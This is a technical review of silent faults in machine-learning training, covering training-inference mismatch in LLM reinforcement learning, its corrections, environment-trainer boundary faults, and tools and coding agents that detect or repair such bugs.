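To show that the mismatch causes harm, an experiment has to remove it and change nothing else. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) does this with VeXact, an engine that shares the trainer's model code and kernels and matches its probabilities bit for bit. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm with one update per batch and no clipping. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280 and then got worse, and its reward on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534.

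They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO, whose clipped loss uses the ratio r of each token's new probability to its old one. If the trainer recomputes the old probability itself, r starts at exactly 1 and the run looks on-policy, even though the engine sampled from a different distribution. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. Using the probabilities that the engine recorded makes the disagreement show up in r, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93, and runs with two other seeds led to the same conclusion.

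During the first 700 steps with recomputed probabilities, the usual estimates of KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, stayed close to those of the healthy run even though the reward was already falling. A direct check of the first ten steps of another run found that 17.3% of the tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to the one indicated by their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

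Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) shows how the fault can stop learning altogether. The company's developers gave a small model the trivial task of writing as little as possible and varied the number format. FP32 is the standard 32-bit format.

| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's calculations | Engine | Learning rate | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
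| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |

In the second row, the problem is that the trainer is more precise than the engine. If the trainer's log-probability for a token is 0.2 above the engine's, r is already e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 before any update, past the usual clipping limit of 1.2. If the token has a positive advantage, the clipping rule drops it from the gradient, although the policy has not changed. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping.

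Its developers conclude that learning fails exactly when the two programs use different precisions, but it also fails in the fifth row, where everything is BF16. This is probably because the small updates disappear. Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, and in BF16, 1 + 0.000001 is still 1. Raising the learning rate tenfold made both failing set-ups learn, so someone tuning it could have got past either fault without finding it.

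In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that numerical error is not the only cause of the instability. They treat the instability as an optimisation problem and propose lowering the learning rate on a schedule. In an accompanying post, Zhang and colleagues report that smaller updates alone held the mismatch down at around step 3,000 in a run with Qwen3-4B. Constant rounding noise would not explain this effect. The finding is compatible with the VeXact results if the mismatch damages the policy and large, erratic updates in turn push the weights to values where the two programs disagree more.

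### Making the two programs agree

The most thorough remedy is to make the engine and the trainer produce bit-identical results. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes checking every kernel call in the forward pass (the calculation from input to probabilities), importing vLLM's fused operations into the trainer, and writing the matching gradient code. Thinking Machines' fixed-order kernels took 42 seconds for a job that ordinary vLLM finished in 26, down from 55 seconds in their first version.

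Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, reports a smaller slowdown. His system for the training framework SkyRL lists every choice that affects rounding and makes both programs follow the list. A full training step took 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225, or 25% longer. For a type of model whose training and generation use different formulas, an earlier method had slowed mathematics workloads by a factor of two to three and a terminal-agent workload by a factor of about five. Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps, but this is weak evidence about longer runs, because the vLLM run in the VeXact experiment looked healthy until step 280.

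Changing the number format is much easier. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 1,460 mathematics questions that a small model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, the accuracy of plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16 for both training and generation, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller, and even a basic policy-gradient method reached 99%. Using FP32 for generation also stabilised BF16 training but made generation almost three times slower. FP16 needs loss scaling, which multiplies the loss so that small gradients do not round to zero, and the researchers concede that overflow could be a problem in very large models.

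In mixture-of-experts models, the inference engine and the trainer can pick different experts for the same token even at higher numerical precision. Routing replay prevents this by recording the engine's choices and reusing them in the trainer. These records take up storage. A model that picks eight experts in each of 48 layers makes 384 choices per token, or 768,000 for an answer of 2,000 tokens. Replay does not remove other rounding differences, and after a few updates the trainer may be using experts that the new weights would not select.

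### Correcting the gradient instead

Importance sampling corrects for the disagreement without removing it, by multiplying each token's gradient by k. Thinking Machines trained one model three ways. Without the correction, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly with the correction, and also when the generation and training code produced bit-identical results.

The exact ratio can be very noisy, because a few tokens have enormous values of k. In a trained model that Yu and colleagues examined, tokens with k above 1 accounted for 99.96% of its variance. Most frameworks therefore use a modified ratio:

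- Truncated importance sampling replaces k with min(k, C), where C is a fixed cap such as 2.
- Masking sets the weight to zero if k falls outside a chosen range, which removes the token from the update.
- Sequence-level versions apply the cap or the mask to the product of all the ratios in an answer.

Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap singles out the wrong tokens. If the trainer puts the odds of a token four times higher than the engine does, k is 3.7 for a token with a trainer probability of 0.1, but only 1.03 for one with a probability of 0.99. A cap of 2 lowers k for the first token and leaves it unchanged for the second, although the programs disagree equally about both. Their method, CIS, uses a cap of 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability, so the caps for these two tokens are 3.07 and 1.023. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over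 three seeds, for some of the methods they compared.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masking (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

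None of the uncorrected averages collapsed, and many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between seeds. FP16 barely helped, unlike in Qi and colleagues' results. The two studies may not conflict, though, because Qi and colleagues combined FP16 with importance sampling when they reported gains on a mixture-of-experts model.

### What users report

The October 2026 survey *From RL Papers to Framework Code* found 48 reports of training failures in 7,075 issues and discussions from seven frameworks. Of the 25 reports that gave a cause, 12 named a mismatch between the code that generates actions and the code that trains the agent, and no other cause appeared in more than five.

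The counts are small, and one reader coded them from titles and opening posts. Users can only name a cause they have heard of, and the mismatch has had a lot of publicity since August 2025. It may also have caused some of the 23 unexplained collapses. The survey therefore shows that users recognise the fault, but not how many runs have it.

The remedies have spread quickly. Six of the seven frameworks offer truncated importance sampling, six offer masking and five offer routing replay. TRL turns truncation on by default when a user generates text with vLLM. Among large models, Ring-1T was trained with masking after its developers tried truncation, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with its own variant of routing replay.

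### Repairing the fault or hiding it

A well-chosen correction can repair the training signal. In the VeXact study, capping each token's ratio and discarding answers with a large total mismatch produced a reward curve close to that of the run with no mismatch. Most users don't have such a run to compare against. A badly chosen setting can be worse than no correction. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13, average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell to 8.9%, far below the 28.9% the model had scored before training. Jiang passes on a report from the company Fireworks of a run in which clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20.

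Even a good correction optimises the trainer's version of the policy, but users get the engine's version. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap. In their test, the only corrected BF16 method that stayed stable reached 95% on the training questions, compared with 99% for FP16, and 34% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 39%. The deployment gap may not explain all of the difference, because the method's noisy weights also slowed its learning.

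The ratio also looks much the same whether the programs disagree because of harmless rounding or because the engine runs the wrong activation function, and a cap keeps the reward rising in either case. It can also miss a disagreement. Yao and colleagues found that vLLM did not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had used for sampling. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, and the engine samples at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the logits. It picks the first token 98% of the time. If the engine reports the unadjusted probability of 0.88 and the trainer also computes 0.88, then k is 1 instead of about 0.90, and the correction does nothing.

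Importance sampling is a reasonable way to correct for the rounding error that remains after someone has worked out why the two programs differ. If it is used earlier, it can hide a bug, much as Adam hides a wrongly scaled loss.

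## Which checks notice a silent fault

Most people judge a training run by its learning curve and conclude that the code works if the return rises and ends roughly where earlier runs ended. Zuo Gou and Chenhao Lu of Tsinghua University tested this habit in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) by planting faults and counting how many the usual checks detected.

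### What a learning curve misses

The boundary in the title is between the code that runs the environment and the trainer, which collects experience and updates the agent. In a small project both run in one process, but in robot learning they often run on separate machines, and every observation, action and reward has to travel between them.

Gou and Lu trained SB3's PPO on four simulated tasks: Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Pusher (a seven-joint arm that pushes an object to a goal). As in RLMutation, they compared faulty runs with healthy ones. They used up to 23 boundary faults, which did things like these:

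- replace an observation, action or reward with zeros, with the previous step's value, or with the value from another copy of the environment
- round a value to 16 bits
- invent the end of an episode, or report a time limit as a genuine ending
- skip a step and make up its result

Two more faults changed only the trainer's log. Each fault affected one value, 1% of the values it could change, or all of them. On Pendulum, faults also affected 0.1% or 10% of the values. Each setting had three seeds.

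Two checks used the learning curves. A gain threshold required the logged return to rise by at least a fixed amount during training, which was 500 points on Pendulum. A seed comparison flagged any run whose final return was more than three standard deviations from the average of ten fault-free seeds.

When only some values were wrong, the gain threshold caught at most 10% of runs and the seed comparison at most 21%. When every value was wrong, the gain threshold caught 43% of runs on Pendulum, 35% on HalfCheetah, 48% on Hopper and 33% on Pusher. The seed comparison caught 38 of 63 such runs on Pendulum. On Pendulum, neither check detected any run in which every reward arrived one step late or the program rounded every observation to 16 bits.

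Seed noise explains most of these misses. On Hopper, changing a single value moved the final return by a median of 197 points, while the standard deviation across healthy seeds was 259. A check that allows for ordinary variation between seeds will therefore miss faults with effects of that size.

A faulty log can make a broken agent look perfect. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero, the logged return was 0, the best possible score on Pendulum, where rewards are penalties. The agents' true returns were between −1,196 and −1,639. The gain threshold caught these runs because the logged return never rose, but anyone who compared only the final logged returns would have picked the broken agent.

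Most of the faults, however, did little damage to the policy. Gou and Lu ran each of 1,060 trained policies for 50 episodes in a fresh, correct environment. Of the 728 boundary-fault runs that had passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. The other five were all on Pendulum, and the experiment had too few fault-free runs to rule out unlucky seeds. Another 106 policies scored below that limit, and all of them had already failed a curve check. On these tasks, the curve checks missed many faults but caught nearly all the policies that scored this badly.

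In 888 of 900 boundary-fault runs, the final weights differed from those of the healthy run with the same seed. Faults in the rewards also changed the logged returns. If such a fault affects only one of two algorithms being compared, a researcher could mistake its effect for a difference between the algorithms.

Most policies survived, but this may not hold in other settings. The four tasks have short lists of numbers as observations and give rewards at nearly every step. Gou and Lu warn that sparse rewards, long episodes, image observations, replay buffers or real robots could change the result. With a replay buffer, an algorithm such as DQN could train on the same corrupted step many times.

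### The step ledger

Gou and Lu's solution is a step ledger, which consists of two records of the same run. A wrapper around the environment records each observation it gave, each action it received and each result it returned. A second wrapper records what the trainer sent and received. A program then compares the two, step by step. In this invented excerpt, the trainer received the reward from step 41 a second time:

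| Step | Reward the environment returned | Reward the trainer received |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 42 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 43 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The ledger caught all 585 boundary-fault runs on the three tasks where Gou and Lu kept one (Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher). It identified the first wrong value each time and raised no false alarm in 81 runs without a boundary fault. It succeeded partly by definition, because a boundary fault is a difference between the two records. The experiment is more useful as evidence of the ledger's overhead. On Pendulum the ledger added a median of 3% to training time and did not change the trained weights. On Hopper it took 150 MB of storage per run.

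The ledger cannot detect a wrong activation function or optimizer. Suppose PPO uses sigmoid instead of tanh. The agent chooses different actions, but the environment still receives the actions the trainer sent, and the trainer still receives the rewards the environment returned, so their records match. The same is true if SGD replaces Adam. This is an inference from the ledger's design, since Gou and Lu did not plant such faults. A mistake inside the environment, such as a reward with the wrong sign, would also go undetected because it would appear identically in both records.

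The ledger also missed the two faults in the trainer's log, because the trainer received the right values and then logged the wrong ones. Gou and Lu caught these faults by keeping a list of finished episodes at the environment and comparing it with the log. The list missed faults in observations and actions, which do not directly change the number, length or return of episodes.

A stricter test is to train twice with the same seed and compare the final weights byte for byte. If one run is known to be good, this would also expose a wrong activation or optimizer. Gou and Lu also moved the environments into a separate process, which should make no difference, and got identical weights in all nine pairs of runs. But the test works only if both runs use the same machine, because two computers may round differently from the first step. It also missed 12 faulty Hopper runs that the ledger caught.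 In those runs the fault had changed the last observation before a fall, which SB3's PPO never reads, though a different trainer might have learned from it.

### Boundary faults in real libraries

Gymnasium is the standard Python library for reinforcement-learning environments. In version 1.3, under one of the settings for restarting finished episodes, its statistics code dropped the first reward of every episode except the first in each copy of the environment. Gou and Lu showed this with an environment that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and then ends, so every episode has a return of 15 and a length of 5. Over six episodes in two copies, Gymnasium recorded the correct figures twice and a return of 14 with a length of 4 the other four times. Version 1.4 fixed the bug.

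The agent still learned from the correct rewards, so only the reported results were wrong. Some of the other faults on their list reached the training data:

| Software | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | Dropped rewards that an agent earned while its opponent was moving |
| PettingZoo 1.22 | Converted one-dimensional continuous actions to whole numbers |
| RLlib | Gave a reward of 0 to an agent that had no last observation |
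| A wrapper for the StarCraft benchmark SMACv2 | Let the trainer learn from filler steps for dead agents as if they were real |
| SuperSuit | Overwrote the last observation of an episode with information from the next reset |
| CleanRL's logging code with Gymnasium 1.3 | Logged no episodes at all |

In PettingZoo, an action of 0.7 would become 0, so a motor that should run at 70% power would stand still. CleanRL specifies Gymnasium 0.29, so its fault appears only if the user installs a newer version.

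### Checks inside the trainer

The easiest way to check for a wrong activation or optimizer is to print the constructed network and optimizer and compare them with the specification. PyTorch lists activation modules by name and shows an optimizer's class, epsilon and weight decay. This would reveal that SB3's DQN had not used the requested tanh activation for image inputs. The printout omits activations that the network's code calls as plain functions, because PyTorch prints only modules.

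Other checks test what the trainer does:

| Check | Fault it would expose | Fault that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight array changes after one update | A layer missing from the optimizer; the Apple-GPU bug that froze an encoder | SGD in place of Adam, because the weights still move |
| The optimizer's averages are not stuck at zero | The Apple-GPU bug, which left v at zero | A wrong epsilon or weight decay |
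| The loss before training has its expected value | Far too large starting weights; a wrongly loaded checkpoint | An extra softmax; any optimizer fault |
| Accumulated gradients equal full-batch gradients | Hugging Face's loss-scaling faults | A wrong activation, which affects both sides equally |
| Outputs equal those of a reference implementation | A wrong activation; wrong weights | Optimizer faults; mistakes that both programs share |

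**Weights and optimizer state.** *torchtest2* runs 18 checks on one batch of data, including the weight-change and starting-loss checks, and takes about a second for a typical model. Its developer planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models that were not used to build the tool. A detection counted only if the tool passed the healthy version of the model.

| Tool | Planted bugs detected | Healthy models flagged |
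|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Monitor that watches loss, gradients and weights for 100 steps | 48% | 13% |
| The older torchtest library | 40% | 24% |
| Training on a single batch until the loss falls | 22% | 0% |
| One training step with a finite loss | 0% | 0% |

Training on a single batch is probably the most common advice for finding bugs in a neural network. It did poorly because most of the planted bugs did not stop the loss from falling. In an earlier test on 103 models, it detected that the last layer was missing from the optimizer only 5% of the time, compared with 96% for torchtest2.

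The 17 planted bugs include no wrong activations or swapped optimizers, so the 78% does not apply to those faults. The developer also reports that the tool gave no warning about a sigmoid network whose first-layer and last-layer gradient norms differed by a factor of 1,000.

Checking only whether an array changed can miss a fault that affects most of its weights. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. In one run, AdamW updated BF16 weights at a learning rate of 0.000005, and rounding erased the updates to 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed. A check on the whole array would still have passed because a few weights did change. Plumbline instead recomputes the expected update in 64-bit arithmetic.

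Optimizer state can also go wrong when a user resumes an interrupted run. In one framework, the optimizer for the model GLM-5.3-Flash did not restore its count of past updates. If the count restarts at 1 while m and v keep their old values, Adam's correction for early updates multiplies m by 10 and √v by about 32, so the next step is about a third of its proper length. After 1,000 updates, the steps would still be a fifth too short. After the restart, the loss was as much as 3.7% away from its value in a run without a break. Two runs without a break never disagreed by more than 0.02%.

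A wrong starting loss can reveal a silent fault. An untrained classifier with C classes should have a loss of about ln(C), and a pretrained model should start at the loss that a trusted program computes for the same weights and data. When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in each of 32 experts. The matrices are square, so no shape check failed. The run started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed Plumbline's checks for stable training.

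An extra softmax leaves the starting loss almost unchanged, but torchtest2 warned about a reported bug of this kind. This is probably because the tool also trains on one batch and checks that the loss falls by 90%, which an extra softmax prevents by keeping a ten-class loss above 1.46. The looser version of that test in the table above requires only a 10% fall, and it missed the bug.

A test of accumulated gradients needs texts of different lengths. It should compare the gradients before clipping and the optimizer step, because both can hide a wrong scale.

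Wen and colleagues use a similar comparison for models that they split across several processors. For each group of layers, they calculate

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the gradient from the training program and g_ref is the gradient from a reference program in 32-bit arithmetic. In one case, weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their proper gradient, which gives s = 7.

The group fails if s is more than four times the larger of two noise levels: the difference between two identical runs and the difference between the reference in BF16 and in FP32. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, healthy steps stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise, and steps that failed because of a known defect reached at least 4.35 times. The limit of four separates them by a small margin, so a fault with a weaker effect could pass.

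**Comparison with a reference.** Comparing outputs with a reference is the most direct behavioural test for a wrong activation. Swapping tanh for ReLU changes the outputs by far more than rounding does, but Gemma's two versions of GELU differ by at most 0.0005. BF16 numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.016 apart, so rounding would usually hide that difference for outputs in that range, and the comparison needs FP32.

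Amazon's system applies this idea to the whole training process, from the input text to the exported weights. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. Comparisons with a reference found 29 of the 32 first. Complete training runs found 21 of the 61 first, but only one of those was silent. At least 16 silent problems were in runs that looked healthy to the end. *TTrace* also shows a silent bug whose loss and gradient-norm curves stay close to the correct ones for many steps. It compares intermediate values with those of a reference program instead of relying on these curves.

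A new model may not have a reference implementation yet. Hugging Face had no implementation of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash when Wen and colleagues tested it, so they could not use their gradient check to tell whether that model's layers were correct.

According to *torchtest2*, a system named TrainCheck learns rules from training programs that already work, and it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training iteration. It needs records of correct runs, which people may not have when writing a new model.

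### Two independent training programs

Differential testing usually compares single operations or the outputs of a finished model. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, extended it to a whole training run. They adapted Alibaba's small language model Qwen3-0.6B to 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with PyTorch and once with numbat, a separate framework that they had written in the programming language Zig. The two programs share no code. They compared them at four levels:

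1. Before training, both programs must compute the same loss on the same data. Both gave 3.672389.
2. After loading the model, the weights must match.
3. Both must turn each training example into the same sequence of tokens.
4. During training, the losses on held-out data must stay close together.

At 42 points during training, the held-out losses differed by 0.134% on average and by at most 0.316%. The median gradient norms were 3.238 and 3.240.

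Getting the programs to agree exposed 17 faults, five of which had caused visible failures. In the most harmful one, a program formatted text with a generic chat layout instead of the one Qwen3 was trained on, which raised the held-out loss by 0.15 while every training metric looked normal. Two arithmetic faults together changed the held-out loss by only 0.0003. One of these was a wrong gradient for matrices whose numbers were not in order in memory, the same condition that triggered the Apple-GPU bug.

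This is a single case, but Amazon's results suggest the same thing. Of its 32 silent problems, 11 came from wrong tokens or wrong choices of which tokens to learn from, more than from any other category. In one, GLM-5.3-Flash did not learn to end its replies because the training code left out the token that marks the end.

Running the numbat version from other programming languages revealed further faults. When Tran and Dang controlled it from Go, Go's memory manager did not track the program's graphics memory use, and training became 2.6 times slower, though the losses were identical. Another fault caused the evaluation to run without the newly trained weights, so the held-out loss stayed at its starting value, as if the model had failed to learn.

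The average gap of 0.134% is hard to interpret because Tran and Dang used only one seed and do not know how much two runs of the same program would differ. The gap is about 0.003 in loss, ten times the effect of the two arithmetic faults, so faults of that size could remain in either program. They also reconstructed their list of which check found which fault from development notes, rather than planting each fault again.

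The second run cost about as much as the first, but comparing the loss before training takes only minutes. Comparing the tokens for a few examples would have exposed the formatting fault.

### Searching libraries for silent bugs

A library can have bugs even when the user's checks are sound. Fuzzing tools search for these bugs by generating many test programs. They find crashes easily, but to find a silent bug they also need a rule that defines the correct result. TransFuzz, a tool built by Zhang and colleagues, takes those rules from old bug reports.

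TransFuzz uses language models at each stage. It reads the report of a fixed bug and extracts the function involved, the conditions that triggered the bug and the test that revealed it. It then looks for functions that do a similar job, writes a test for each and runs it. If a test signals a bug, the tool records what the program did and checks whether the test makes sense. In one case, compiled code had given different results for a × b and b × a. TransFuzz transferred the test for that bug to `fmod`, which computes the remainder of a division. The order of the inputs matters in division, so the test failed on correct code, and the tool discarded it.

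TransFuzz used 7,466 old PyTorch issues to find 79 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore. The PyTorch part cost about $89 in model fees. Of the 79 bugs, 31 were silent, all in PyTorch, and 23 of those had existed for more than three years. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31. The silent bugs include a wrong gradient in the hardswish activation function, wrong outputs from two addition functions, and seed-setting functions that misbehave in compiled code. Seven of the 31 were only misleading messages, so fewer than 31 could change a trained agent.

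About 29% of TransFuzz's reports of silent bugs were false alarms, which can be hard to tell from real bugs. In one case, TransFuzz reported that compiled code gave different gradients for an attention layer. PyTorch's developers initially marked the report as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they decided that the difference was acceptable rounding.

### Whether a known bug affects a program

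After developers fix a library bug, users still have to find out whether it affected their programs. Release notes rarely help, because they may not mention which settings trigger the bug. *DepRadar* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a user's program against a fix. Language-model agents read the discussion and code of the fix and describe the conditions that trigger the bug. The tool then searches the program for those conditions and confirms that the settings it names appear in the code.

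One fix corrected a fast attention routine in Transformers on Huawei's Ascend chips. The library scaled the attention scores wrongly if a user enabled the routine without setting its `softmax_scale` argument. Gao and colleagues found an autonomous-driving project whose code met these conditions and whose developers did not know about the bug.

They tested the tool on Transformers and on NVIDIA's Megatron, whose fixes often come without any discussion:

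| Library | Affected programs or fixes found | False alarms among unaffected ones | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 61 of 68 (90%) | 15 of 54 (28%) | 80% |
| Megatron | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 37 (22%) | 60% |

For Megatron, many fixes were checked against one large program, MindSpeed. MindSpeed's developers confirmed all 12 cases and rated four as high risk. One was a missing correction to the gradient scale. Another gave some image-encoder weights inconsistent gradients and led to visibly distorted output.

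The 80% for Transformers probably overstates how often DepRadar's warnings would be right in ordinary use. Gao and colleagues chose programs by searching for code that used the functions and settings involved in each bug, so more than half of their sample was affected. If only 50 of 1,000 programs were affected and the error rates stayed the same, DepRadar would correctly flag about 45 and wrongly flag about 264, so only 15% of its warnings would be right. Programs that never use the faulty function should be easier to clear, which would raise that figure. DepRadar also works only after somebody has noticed and fixed the bug.

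### Coding agents

An AI coding agent found the 61 problems in Amazon's study. The agent reads a framework's documentation, chooses which checks to run, starts the jobs and proposes causes for failures. Fixed rules, rather than the agent, determine what counts as a pass. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer confirms it. The diagnosis traced the problem to the faulty code in 50 of the 61 cases. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many faults the frameworks contained.

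*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, a benchmark that avoids that problem by using planted bugs. Each task gives an AI system a complete code repository with one training bug that raises no error. In one task an optimizer reuses old state after a gradient disappears, and in another an epoch finishes without processing any data. The system has to reproduce the bug, repair it and run a command that demonstrates the repair. A hidden test then checks the repaired code, so a correct explanation without a working fix does not pass.
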